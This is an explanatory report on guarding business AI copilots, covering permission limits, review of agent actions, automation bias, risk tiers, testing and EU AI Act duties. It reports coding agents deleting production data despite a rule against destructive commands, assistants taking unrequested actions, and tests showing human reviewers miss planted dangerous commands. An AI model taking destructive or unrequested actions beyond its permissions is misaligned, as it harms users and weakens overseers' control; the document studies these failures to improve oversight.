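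According to *Changelog #0288* (2026), Railway applied the same 48-hour deletion delay to its programming interface after the PocketOS accident. It also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make the scope of each token clearer. Abdelwahab writes that "this issue can't happen moving forward", which is true only of immediate, permanent deletion. The delay would not have prevented the outage, and it will not help a customer who takes three days to notice missing data.

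PocketOS also had a written rule. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, quotes the agent as saying that its instructions forbade destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, so the rule as quoted did not cover commands to Railway. A token with narrower permissions would have blocked the deletion whatever the instructions said.

Both accidents involved coding agents, which often have broader access than a copilot that handles refunds. The accidents are good evidence about credentials and the ability to undo actions, but little evidence of how often office copilots cause damage. Reports of such deletions have continued, including *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026).

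### A test in a client management program

Sohail and Haider tested their controls on 25 requests, most of them designed to provoke mistakes. Some requests asked for forbidden actions, left out necessary details or referred to a client named John when there were three. They ran each request once with all the controls on and once with three of them off. In the weaker version, the system showed the model every action regardless of the user's permissions, skipped its check of the values and approved every plan automatically. The company program's own permission checks stayed on in both versions.

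| | All controls on | Three controls off |
|---|---|---|
| Requests handled correctly | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Harmful changes | 0 | 2 |
| Requests that needed a person's help | 8 | 0 |
| Average time for a routine action | About 6 seconds | About 4.5 seconds |

The controls made the copilot more useful as well as safer, partly because they produced better error messages. When a user asked for a new client record for "Acme", the full system reported that the email address and phone number were missing, and the model asked the user for them. Without the controls, the model received only a general error and guessed values until its third attempt succeeded. The researchers counted this as a success, although it may have left invented contact details in the record.

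The two systems differed most on ambiguous requests and tasks with several steps. The full system handled five of these seven cases correctly, and the weaker one handled none. The researchers switched off three controls together, so the results don't show how much each one contributed.

Sohail and Haider argue that one run is enough to test a rule written in code, since the rule blocks a forbidden action every time. This is fair for permissions, as long as the code is correct, but not for ambiguous names, where the outcome also depends on what the model writes. With no harmful changes in 25 runs, the true rate of harmful changes on similar requests could be as high as 11%. The test also used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, and the researchers were evaluating their own system. They claim that it works 13.5 times as fast as a person, but they relied on industry figures for manual work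 and did not time any employees.

Rules can also block correct work. One of the contracts lacked some default values, so the system rejected updates to a client record five times in a row before the developers corrected the contract.

### Steering to a safer action

Blocking an action leaves the task unfinished, and stopping can itself be dangerous. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, built a guardrail called ReGuard that replaces risky actions. They trained a small language model in simulators to estimate a safety margin, Q(z, a), which is the closest the agent would come to failure if it took action a in situation z and then did everything possible to stay safe. In a driving task, failure means hitting an obstacle or leaving the road. ReGuard allows the proposed action if Q is above zero. Otherwise, it substitutes one that it predicts will be safer.

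The main test used a simulated car driven by a language model. A guardrail trained for comparison, which could only stop the car, had the lowest failure rate because stopping ended the simulation before a crash. But with it, the car reached its goal no more often than with no guardrail. ReGuard got the car to its goal more often than any other realistic guardrail tested.

Adding a recovery method to the stopping guardrail helped little because the guardrail raised an alarm only when the next action would cause a crash, which was often too late to steer away. Business processes can have the same problem. For example, a check that blocks a copilot from creating a replacement order comes too late if the copilot has already cancelled the customer's original order.

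A much smaller test, with eight online shopping carts, was closer to office work. An agent had to bring each cart's total below $50 by removing at most five items. ReGuard succeeded with seven carts, while the same small model without the training succeeded with five. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven without any special training, so a capable model may need less of it.

Most companies can get much of the benefit with a fixed fallback. Unlike a car heading for an obstacle, a refund can usually wait an hour, so the safe action is to stop and pass the case to an employee. For the cancelled order, the software could restore the original order before passing the case on. A trained guardrail like ReGuard needs a simulator that shows the consequences of each action, and few companies have one for their own processes.

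### When a permitted action is wrong

Suppose an employee takes a phone call and tells the copilot, "Refund John for the kettle." Two customers named John have each bought a $60 kettle, and the model picks the wrong John. The refund rule allows the payment because the order belongs to the customer the model named, has not been refunded, and is below $100. In the website chat, the login would have prevented this mistake, but here the model supplies both the customer and the order, so checking that they match can't reveal that it chose the wrong John.

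Both harmful changes in Sohail and Haider's test were of this kind. In one, the model added a note to the wrong client's record, and in the other, it entered incorrect data for a client it had misidentified. The company program's checks did not catch either change because the user had permission to make such changes and the data had the right form.

The full system reduces this risk by having the user resolve ambiguous requests. When a search for "John" finds three clients, the software returns all three and makes no change until the user chooses one. The full system requested clarification in three of the four ambiguous cases, while the weaker version did so in one. But the question appears only if the search finds more than one match. If an employee says "John Smith" when she means John Doe, the search finds a single client and the software doesn't request clarification.

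The retailer can require the employee herself to type in an order number that the caller reads out. The software can then check the proposed refund against information that didn't come from the model. A preview showing the customer's address and last purchase also helps the employee notice if the refund is about to go to the wrong John. An emailed receipt is less useful because it goes to the person who received the money by mistake.

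Other wrong refunds would pass even if they went to the right customer. For example, *MemEvoBench* describes a full refund for one missing accessory, which would pass because it is no larger than the price paid. The retailer could add a rule for missing accessories, but only if it thought of the case first. Its amount limits at least cap the loss at $100 for each wrong refund that passes without approval and $2,000 for a whole day of them. To catch a wrong refund before it goes out, somebody has to compare it with what the customer asked for, which takes longer than reading a preview.

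## Do the people who review a copilot's work catch its mistakes?

If the refund to the wrong John goes to a supervisor for approval, her preview shows a real customer, a real order and the correct price. She can catch the mistake only if she knows who phoned. In experiments with planted mistakes, reviewers caught from about one in seven to more than four in five. The rate depended on the kind of mistake and on what the reviewers knew, and it fell as they approved more harmless requests.

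### What a reviewer needs

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and put errors into some of them. Each screen showed one figure, the table it came from and the rules for a valid figure. Workers spent a little under a minute on each figure.

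| Error in the figure | Caught | A similar mistake at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% | A refund of $46 on a $64 order |
| Right table, wrong year or category | 77% | The price comes from the customer's previous order |
| Breaks the rules for a valid figure | 31% | A refund for opened food, which the policy excludes |

The rules were on every screen, so the workers who missed the third kind of error had the information but could not apply it. Offering a small bonus to the most accurate tenth made no difference, which suggests that effort does not make up for missing knowledge. Workers who took longer over the whole task caught more errors, but they also rejected more correct figures.

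A reviewer also has to see what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that uninformative approval prompts contributed to 31 of 290 reports of trouble with AI agents and files. The prompts showed the command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some got advice from a model that ignored gender and nationality. Others got advice from a model that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans, and the researchers warned them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The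 two groups followed the advice equally often.

In interviews and workshops afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. The fieldwork dates from 2023 and used simple statistical models, but people who review a copilot's work probably also need clear authority to override it. The retailer's supervisor needs to know which refunds she must refuse, and that nobody will hold a refusal against her.

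Finally, mistakes have to turn up often enough to keep the supervisor looking for them. If one preview in 500 is wrong and she sees 100 a day, she will see an average of one mistake every five working days. On most days, she would get the same results by approving everything as by reading every line.

### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. It can affect even a careful reader on the first item she reviews, because the suggestion influences how she weighs the evidence. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission. A supervisor makes an error of commission if she approves a refund the copilot suggested when the order record contradicts it. She makes an error of omission if a customer mentions a burn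 from a faulty kettle and she doesn't report it because the copilot didn't flag it.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which users of its coding agent click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

The mechanisms overlap. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey attributed both automation complacency and automation bias to how people allocate attention. The mechanisms still call for different remedies. Fewer requests may relieve fatigue, but a supervisor who reads every request and still trusts the copilot too much needs better evidence or a reason to form her own view.

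### How well do professionals check AI advice?

In the best-known early study, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) gave management consultants a business problem chosen to be too hard for GPT-4. Consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those who worked without it.

Expertise only partly protects reviewers from accepting an AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

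Training people to use AI does not remove the problem either. In a trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. The group given suggestions with serious errors inserted had significantly lower diagnostic reasoning scores than the group given error-free suggestions. Because every physician had access to AI, the results don't show how much of the gap came from misleading advice and how much from the lack of good advice.

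Questioning a copilot can make its mistakes harder to catch. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes a study of consultants who tried to check a language model's business recommendations. The model's replies appealed to logic, trust and emotion, and included large amounts of data and analysis that the consultants had not requested. A supervisor who doubts a refund should therefore check the order record before questioning the copilot.

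Review can also work well. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases. A control group worked alone, and three groups got advice from GPT-4 in different forms, with its mistakes left in. Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than the control group. A bare diagnosis added 5 points and a ranked list of five possible diagnoses added 2.5, but either of these gains could be due to chance.

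The ranked list also made radiologists more likely to accept wrong advice. When the model's first choice was wrong, they still gave that diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with about 30% for those who saw step-by-step reasoning. This is surprising, because a list of alternatives should encourage doubt. Step-by-step reasoning may have helped partly because the advice itself was better. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned this way and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the model was either right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning no longer had a significant effect.

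Evidence from ordinary work is rarer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which physicians received material from a chatbot before seeing real patients. A classifier could barely distinguish their notes from those of physicians without the chatbot, so they do not seem to have simply copied its text. This doesn't show whether they would have noticed a wrong assessment.

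### How often do people approve an agent's actions?

Coding agents provide the best data on permission requests, because they make so many. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of these requests. This rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless, since most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them.

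Planting a dangerous command is a better way to test whether reviewers catch mistakes. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one of the agent's requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue cannot account for most of the failures, because five in six testers missed the danger even early on. Anthropic was also justifying a product change, having replaced most approval requests with an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in a practice environment and had less to lose than a developer whose own files are at risk, so 13.6% may be too low an estimate for real work. A company that relies on an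 approval step would still need its own evidence before assuming that its staff do much better.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that clicking every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster". Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* links 80 of its 290 reports to automatic approval, which users choose to avoid hundreds of requests per session.

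Office staff and customers may behave differently from programmers. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

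| How the assistant got permission | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The user decided on every action | 18 | 60% |
| A model allowed some actions and sent the rest to the user | 10 | 54% |
| The user set rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 11 | 40% |

Without review, all seven actions would have gone through, so asking about every one prevented more than half of them. People were not more careful when they received fewer requests, although a session of about 11 minutes may be too short to cause fatigue. The rules did worst because participants set 81% of them to "ask" and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so a company can't judge its approval step by asking reviewers how much control they feel they have.

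Not every approval in this test was a mistake. Of the participants who decided on every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, but only 35% let it permanently delete an old timesheet.

### Which designs improve review?

The simplest improvement is to ask people to approve a whole plan instead of each action. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, but only 3% of its requests for single actions. Some of those rejections must reflect taste rather than errors, but people evidently engage with a plan, perhaps because they can compare it with what they wanted. A supervisor could approve one plan to cancel an order, send a replacement and refund the postage, instead of approving each step separately.

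Refusing should also take no more effort than approving. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, workers who had to supply the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong flagged fewer errors than workers who only had to click "incorrect". Their overall accuracy did not fall, because they also rejected fewer correct figures, but that is a bad trade when a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm. If approving a refund takes one click and refusing it opens a form, the retailer's supervisor can save time by approving it.

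#### Tools that help with checking

Gordon and colleagues call any tool that helps a user check AI output a "co-audit" tool. In one of their examples, the tool has a model write several versions of an answer and marks the sentences on which the versions disagree, so the user knows where to look. They argue that frequent checks of small outputs need a tool as light as a spelling checker, while a finished report justifies a more detailed one. Their 2023 paper proposes a direction for research and does not prove that such tools work.

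A later trial supports the idea that reviewers do better when they can see how reliable the advice is likely to be. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained a serious error in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a red, yellow or green rating of each recommendation, averaged from the verdicts of three other models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be small. Because the group saw both the benchmark result and the colours, their effects can't be separated. A wrong green rating could also reassure a reviewer who would otherwise have checked the advice.

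#### Sources beside each claim

Placing the relevant passage next to each statement saves the reviewer a search. This should matter, because *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Beck and colleagues always showed workers the source table, and the workers caught about four in five of the errors they could find by checking against it. The experiment does not measure how much the table helped, because nobody worked without it. Showing the source also has a clear limit, since workers usually missed rule errors even with both the table and the rules in view.

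If a copilot chooses the wrong John's order, a reviewer can catch the mistake by checking the record against the order number the caller reads out. Checking it against a second copy of the same record wouldn't help, because the two would match.

#### The reviewer's own answer first

A company can hide the copilot's suggestion until the reviewer has recorded her own decision. She then cannot anchor on the suggestion, and agreeing with it takes as much work as disagreeing. This design targets automation bias directly, but it loses most of the time the copilot saves and doesn't help a reviewer who doesn't know the rule. It suits a small sample of cases, or decisions such as rejecting a job applicant, where the company wants an independent judgement anyway. The case for it relies on this reasoning and on Beck and colleagues' finding about effort, which is weaker evidence than a direct trial on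 office work.

#### Planted errors

The retailer could use a test like Anthropic's to measure the supervisor's attention, by inserting 20 wrong refunds among a month's real previews and counting how many she refuses. The software must ensure that approving a planted refund pays nobody, as Anthropic did by changing only the text on the screen. If she catches 13 of the 20, the best estimate of her detection rate is 65%, but with so few cases the true rate could be between about 41% and 85%. The planted refunds also have to resemble real mistakes, because a supervisor who notices a $6,000 refund for a kettle may still miss a refund to the wrong John.

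Planting errors seems more useful for measuring how well reviewers catch mistakes than for keeping them attentive. Beck and colleagues showed some workers three wrong figures at the start and others three correct ones, and the two groups did equally well afterwards. Each session had only ten figures, so regular planted errors might still help keep a supervisor alert over months of routine work. The retailer can find out by comparing her results before and after.

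#### A second reviewer

For rare and expensive cases, a company can require two people to approve. The second reviewer adds less than expected, because both tend to miss the same things. Suppose half of the mistakes are wrong digits, half break a rule, and each reviewer catches them at the rates that Beck and colleagues measured. One reviewer catches about 57% of all mistakes. A second would raise that to 81% if their misses were independent, but only to about 75% because rule errors are hard for everyone to catch. The combined rate will be even lower if the second person sees that a colleague has already approved.

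A second reviewer should therefore have different knowledge from the first, such as an accountant reviewing after a sales manager. Software can also be the second reviewer. In Anthropic's test, the automatic check blocked 800 dangerous commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that the check had allowed, so human review added almost nothing to the software. But those commands were recognizable as dangerous from their text alone. A person who remembers the phone call can notice that the copilot has the wrong John, even when software has no record of the call.

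### Does required review legitimise flawed systems?

Regulators increasingly treat a human reviewer as a necessary safeguard, according to the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025). The policy scholar Ben Green argues that people cannot perform the oversight that rules for government algorithms require of them, so the rules legitimize flawed systems and shift the blame to reviewers. A company can do the same when it buys an unreliable copilot, has a busy employee review the output at the end of the process, and names her as the person responsible.

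Participants who reviewed every action in Yan's test stopped 60% of the unrequested ones, and most workers in Beck and colleagues' study noticed wrong digits. Hila Lifshitz, who co-wrote the research on consultants and persuasive AI, told MIT Sloan that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised," but the published results do not support so broad a claim. Defenders of review can fairly say that a check that removes half of the errors is worth having, provided that someone has measured how well it works and the company does not expect it to catch everything.

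Green's criticism is strongest where reviewers handle many similar requests in a row, or where the copilot's bias matches what the company seems to want. A 5% detection rate late in a session offers little protection, and the personnel and banking professionals followed discriminatory advice even after a warning. The European Commission's summary of that study (EU Policy Lab, 2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

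Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, proposes using human monitors only where evidence shows that they prevent harm in the case at hand, a standard that fits both sets of results. This puts the burden of proof on the company instead of the reviewer. If the retailer's supervisor catches only two of 20 planted refunds, the retailer has learned that its approval step doesn't work, and it has little ground to blame her for the next refund that goes to the wrong customer. It should then improve the preview, send her fewer cases or tighten the limits in software.

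## How does a company choose and combine guardrails for a process?

The right replacement for a weak approval step depends on the task. Nobody needs to approve every summary of a staff meeting, but a tool that ranks job applicants can do serious harm even when a person makes the final choice. Companies can sort tasks into risk tiers that set how much testing and review each task gets. The retailer's refund copilot is an example of this procedure, from the first proposal until the retailer switches the copilot off.

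### Who makes the decisions

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four responsibilities: owning a risk, supporting and monitoring its management, overseeing it, and giving assurance that the controls work. The document interprets a code for AI model developers, but a company that buys a copilot can divide the work the same way.

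At the retailer, the head of customer service is responsible for the risks of the refund copilot. Her department benefits from faster refunds, so it should also be accountable for incorrect ones. A small risk team, with members from software, legal and data protection, advises her and tracks the copilot's errors. A director oversees her and the team and can refuse a launch. An internal auditor who had no part in building the copilot checks the guardrails once a year.

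### From a description to a risk tier

The head of customer service begins by writing down what the copilot will do, which records it can open, which functions it can call and who could be harmed. People outside the conversation are easy to overlook. If the copilot confuses two customers named John and refunds the wrong one, the other has to wait for his money, and the employee who took the call may be blamed.

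She and the risk team then rate each possible accident in three ways:

- **Severity** is the harm to the person worst affected by a single accident.
- **Likelihood** is the expected number of accidents a year. An error in one refund out of 1,000 sounds rare, but at 25 refunds a day it happens about nine times a year.
- **Reversibility** depends on whether staff can undo the harm, and also on whether anyone will notice it in time.

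A common shortcut is to score severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiply them. This gives a frequent nuisance (1 × 5) the same score as a rare disaster (5 × 1). The retailer can avoid this with a fixed rule that puts any task that could cause a severe and irreversible accident in the high tier, however rare the accident is.

| Task | Accident that decides the tier | Severity | Likelihood | Can staff undo it? | Tier |
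|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising ordinary meetings | The summary gives a wrong deadline | Low | Frequent | Yes, if someone who attended reads it | Low |
| Answering customers from policy documents | A customer relies on a false promise | Medium | Occasional | Usually, at a cost | Medium |
| Approving refunds from order records | A stranger receives a customer's address | High | Rare | No | High |
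| Ranking job applicants | Qualified people from one group lose their chance of an interview | High | Hard to estimate | Rarely, because few learn why they failed | High |

These ratings are judgements, and another company could reasonably rate the tasks differently. The second task would move to the high tier if the retailer connected the copilot to order records. A summary of a disciplinary meeting does not belong in the low tier.

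The team rates each task as if it had no guardrails. Otherwise the $100 limit might put refunds in a lower tier, and someone could later remove the limit because it looked excessive for a low-risk task.

A copilot can also change tiers without any change to its software. For example, an employee could paste 40 CVs into the meeting assistant and ask for the best five. Schneider, Abraham and Meske (2024), in *Governance of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Companies*, argue that generative AI differs from older business AI in this way. Users can reconfigure what the tool does, so a company cannot fully settle its risk when approving it. The retailer should therefore approve each task rather than the product as a whole, and the risk team should check the logs for uses that nobody proposed.

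### Matching guardrails to accidents

The tier determines how much testing a task needs and who approves the launch. A department head can approve a low-tier task alone. A medium-tier task also needs the risk team's agreement, and a high-tier task needs the director's. The choice of guardrails depends on which accidents the task could cause.

For meeting summaries, the existing file permissions and a quick read by someone who attended are usually enough. Answers to customers need approved sources, a groundedness check and dates calculated by ordinary code, because the company may be liable for a false promise. Refunds need a credential with narrow permissions, limits on amounts and approval for large sums.

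Ranking applicants is in the same tier as refunds but is much harder to protect, because software can cap a wrong refund at $100 but can't limit an unfair ranking in the same way. Having a human make the final decision is also weak protection, because professionals readily followed discriminatory advice. The head of personnel would need to compare regularly how often the tool favours each group, and might reasonably decide not to use the tool.

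One general copilot that performs all four tasks would need access to policies, orders, payments and job applications. In Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026), Sharda Tickoo of the security company TrendAI describes using several specialised agents instead, each with a narrow job. A mistake by the meeting assistant then cannot affect the payment system, but the company has more accounts, tests and settings to maintain.

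### Why multiplying error rates misleads

Companies combine guardrails because each one misses some errors. Suppose 1,000 proposed refunds each contain an error, and three layers check them: a rule in software, a judge model and a supervisor. Each layer misses 20% of the errors. If the layers fail independently, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the errors, or 8, get past all three.

Now suppose that 100 of the 1,000 errors are undetectable by all three layers, as a refund to the wrong John might be when every record looks correct. Each layer still misses 200 errors in total, so it misses 100 of the other 900, or one in nine. About 900 × (1/9)³ = 1.2 of those 900 errors get past all three layers. Adding the 100 undetectable ones gives about 101 errors, or 10.1%. This is more than twelve times the first estimate, even though testing each layer separately gives the same 20% miss rate in both cases.

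In general, if each of k layers misses a share m of all errors, and a share c is invisible to every layer, the share that gets through is

c + (1 − c) × [(m − c) / (1 − c)]ᵏ.

This assumes that the layers fail independently on the visible errors. As k grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but c does not change. In the example, a fourth layer of the same kind would lower the total only from 10.12% to 10.01%. A fourth layer with new information, such as an order number that the caller reads out, could lower the total to about 2% if it missed 20% of all errors independently of the others.

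Guardrails can share a blind spot when they rely on the same source, such as an outdated returns policy that misleads both the groundedness check and the supervisor. Blind spots can also come from using the same model to write and judge answers. Furmakiewicz and colleagues warn that AI evaluators tend to prefer answers written by the same model, which is a reason to use a different model as the judge.

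The 10% in the example is invented, and the retailer has to find its own figure. It can send a few hundred planted errors through the whole chain and count how many get through. Testing each layer separately would not reveal the overlap.

False alarms also add up. If three layers each wrongly stop 5% of correct refunds, independently of one another, about 14% of correct refunds will be stopped by at least one layer. The figure is lower if the layers tend to stop the same refunds.

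### Testing before launch

Furmakiewicz and colleagues describe how Microsoft tested a copilot that answers shop employees' questions about store procedures. An employee might ask how to process a jewellery return, which can require different steps from the return of a damaged item. Microsoft's method has four stages: identify the possible harms, measure them, reduce them, and plan the live operation. Teams repeat some or all of the stages as they find new problems.

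To measure quality, the team wrote a varied set of questions from partner companies' documents, with a reference answer for each. A good response had to be grounded in the documents, relevant to the question and situation, clear, complete, and acceptable overall to human judges. To test safety, the team looked for sensitive content such as violence or hate, responses that ignored the copilot's instructions, and unsupported statements. Both sets of tests covered groundedness because an invented returns procedure is a poor answer and could also cause harm.

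Reading every answer would exhaust the human labellers and make them less accurate, so a model first sorted the answers and separated out those it classified with low confidence. People labelled answers from this low-confidence group and checked the model's high-confidence classifications, usually by sampling as many as the budget allowed.

The team found that poor answers often came from retrieving the wrong document, so it concentrated on the search. The evaluating model also misread company acronyms when it checked groundedness, so the team added software that recognises such terms.

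Furmakiewicz and colleagues say that the share of unsafe responses fell, but they give no figures. Their account shows that the method is workable, but not how much it helps. The copilot they describe also only answers questions. After each refund test, the retailer's risk team should compare the order and payment records with the correct ones and check what the copilot told the customer. The tests should include ordinary requests, ambiguous names, missing details and conflicting policies.

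Teams often have to choose between versions of a copilot, some more helpful and others more cautious. Furmakiewicz and colleagues suggest plotting the versions by quality, safety and cost. A company can then set a minimum quality and choose the safest version that meets it. For a high-tier task, the retailer should also set a minimum for safety and launch nothing if no version meets both minimums. The risk team presents the results, and the director decides.

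To be 95% confident that fewer than one refund in 1,000 goes wrong, the retailer would need to run about 3,000 realistic test cases without an error.

### Release, monitoring and incidents

The retailer can start by letting the copilot propose refunds while employees still issue them by hand. Software records every difference between the proposed and issued refunds, and nobody loses money if the copilot is wrong. The head of customer service then lets the copilot issue refunds for one customer in ten, later for half, and finally for everyone. She sets the conditions for each expansion in advance so that she isn't swayed by enthusiasm or a deadline.

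A small release mainly limits damage. If it covers one-tenth of 25 refunds a day, it will handle 50 refunds in 20 days. Even if all 50 are correct, the true error rate could still be as high as 6%. But a frequent fault should show up at this stage, and it will affect far fewer customers than after a full launch.

Once the copilot is running, the risk team tracks the number of reversed refunds, complaints, blocked actions and requests for approval. A sudden fall in blocked actions needs the same attention as a rise, because a check may have stopped working. The team can review a weekly sample of completed refunds to find errors that triggered no alert. It can also submit a few deliberate errors each week to confirm that the guardrails still respond.

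Any employee who sees a serious error should be able to stop the copilot at once, but only the head of customer service should be able to restart it. After an incident, staff work through these steps:

1. Disable the copilot's credential and send new requests to employees.
2. Use the logs to find every customer affected, including those who haven't complained.
3. Reverse the wrong actions where possible and tell the people harmed.
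4. Find the cause, correct it and add the case to the test set.
5. Restart with a small share of requests.

### Model updates and retirement

A new model version can behave differently under the same instructions, so the retailer needs to rerun the whole test set before switching. Even if the new version fails only 8 of 300 cases and the old one failed 10, it may handle dates better but have started to reveal addresses. The risk team should therefore read every case that the old version passed and the new one fails. It should also retest after changes to the system prompt, the available functions or the returns policy.

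The retailer can keep the old version ready in case the new one causes trouble, though usually only until the supplier withdraws it. If the supplier updates the model without warning, regular planted tests may be the only way to notice. Before signing the contract, a company should ask for notice of updates.

When the copilot is no longer worth its cost, the head of customer service decides to retire it. Staff revoke its credentials, because a forgotten credential can still cause damage after everyone has stopped using the copilot. They also remove its functions and delete stored memories and search indexes that nobody else needs. They keep the logs for as long as the law or a possible dispute requires.

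### How the steps map on to NIST and ISO/IEC 42001

The US standards agency NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework has four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities, Map covers the setting and possible harms, Measure covers testing, and Manage covers decisions about how to respond. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI.

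| Step | Who decides at the retailer | NIST function | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the task and who could be hurt | Head of customer service | Map | Context and impact assessment |
| Rate the risks and assign a tier | Risk team | Map | Risk assessment |
| Choose guardrails | Head of customer service, with the risk team | Manage | Risk treatment |
| Test | Risk team sets the tests | Measure | Operation |
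| Approve the launch of a high-tier task | Director | Manage | Operation |
| Monitor | Risk team, with a yearly check by the auditor | Measure and Manage | Performance evaluation |
| Handle incidents | Any employee may stop; the head restarts | Manage | Improvement |
| Retest after an update | Risk team | Measure | Operation |
| Retire the copilot | Head of customer service | Govern and Manage | Operation |

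Govern runs through every row, because somebody has to give these people their authority.

NIST's 2024 generative AI profile lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or worsens, including false statements (which NIST calls "confabulation"), loss of privacy, harmful bias and excessive trust in AI. The retailer can use the profile as a checklist when describing a task. But the list has no separate category for wrong actions, such as mistaken refunds, so a company that relied on it alone could overlook one of the main dangers of current copilots.

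An outside body can certify a company under ISO/IEC 42001, but NIST offers no certificate for its framework. A certificate may reassure a business customer that the company has a procedure and follows it, but it doesn't show that the refund copilot makes few mistakes.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes special duties on companies that use "high-risk" systems. Of the retailer's four tasks, only ranking applicants clearly belongs in this category. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes filtering applications and evaluating candidates, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes. The European Commission's draft guidelines treat tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates as high-risk, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*. Adding an approval step does not remove the classification, because a tool that materially influences an employment decision may be high-risk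 even when a person makes the final one (Angene, 2026, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*).

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties of companies that use such a system. They must:

- follow the supplier's instructions and, where they control the input data, make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
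- monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think that it presents a risk as the Act defines it, and report serious incidents immediately;
- keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise;
- inform affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work, and tell applicants that the system is helping to decide about them.

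Banks can meet the general monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in EU financial services law.

Under Article 14 of the Act, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, the supplier has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The company using the system then has to put that oversight into practice. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart is not enough. A company needs a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a defined trigger for intervention, a way to escalate problems, and a record of what happens when the system goes wrong.

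These duties do not apply yet. Under the amended dates in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they start on December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as recruitment, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in certain regulated products. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. A private company's ranking tool already in service on the first date is exempt from the rules until its design changes significantly. This gives companies an incentive to launch early, although unfair treatment by an exempt tool harms applicants just as much.

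The law firm Hogan Lovells points out that a general-purpose copilot can also come under the high-risk rules, depending partly on how its supplier documents the intended uses. If the retailer turned its meeting assistant into a ranking tool, the law could treat the retailer as the new system's provider, with heavier duties. The original supplier would not have to help if it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

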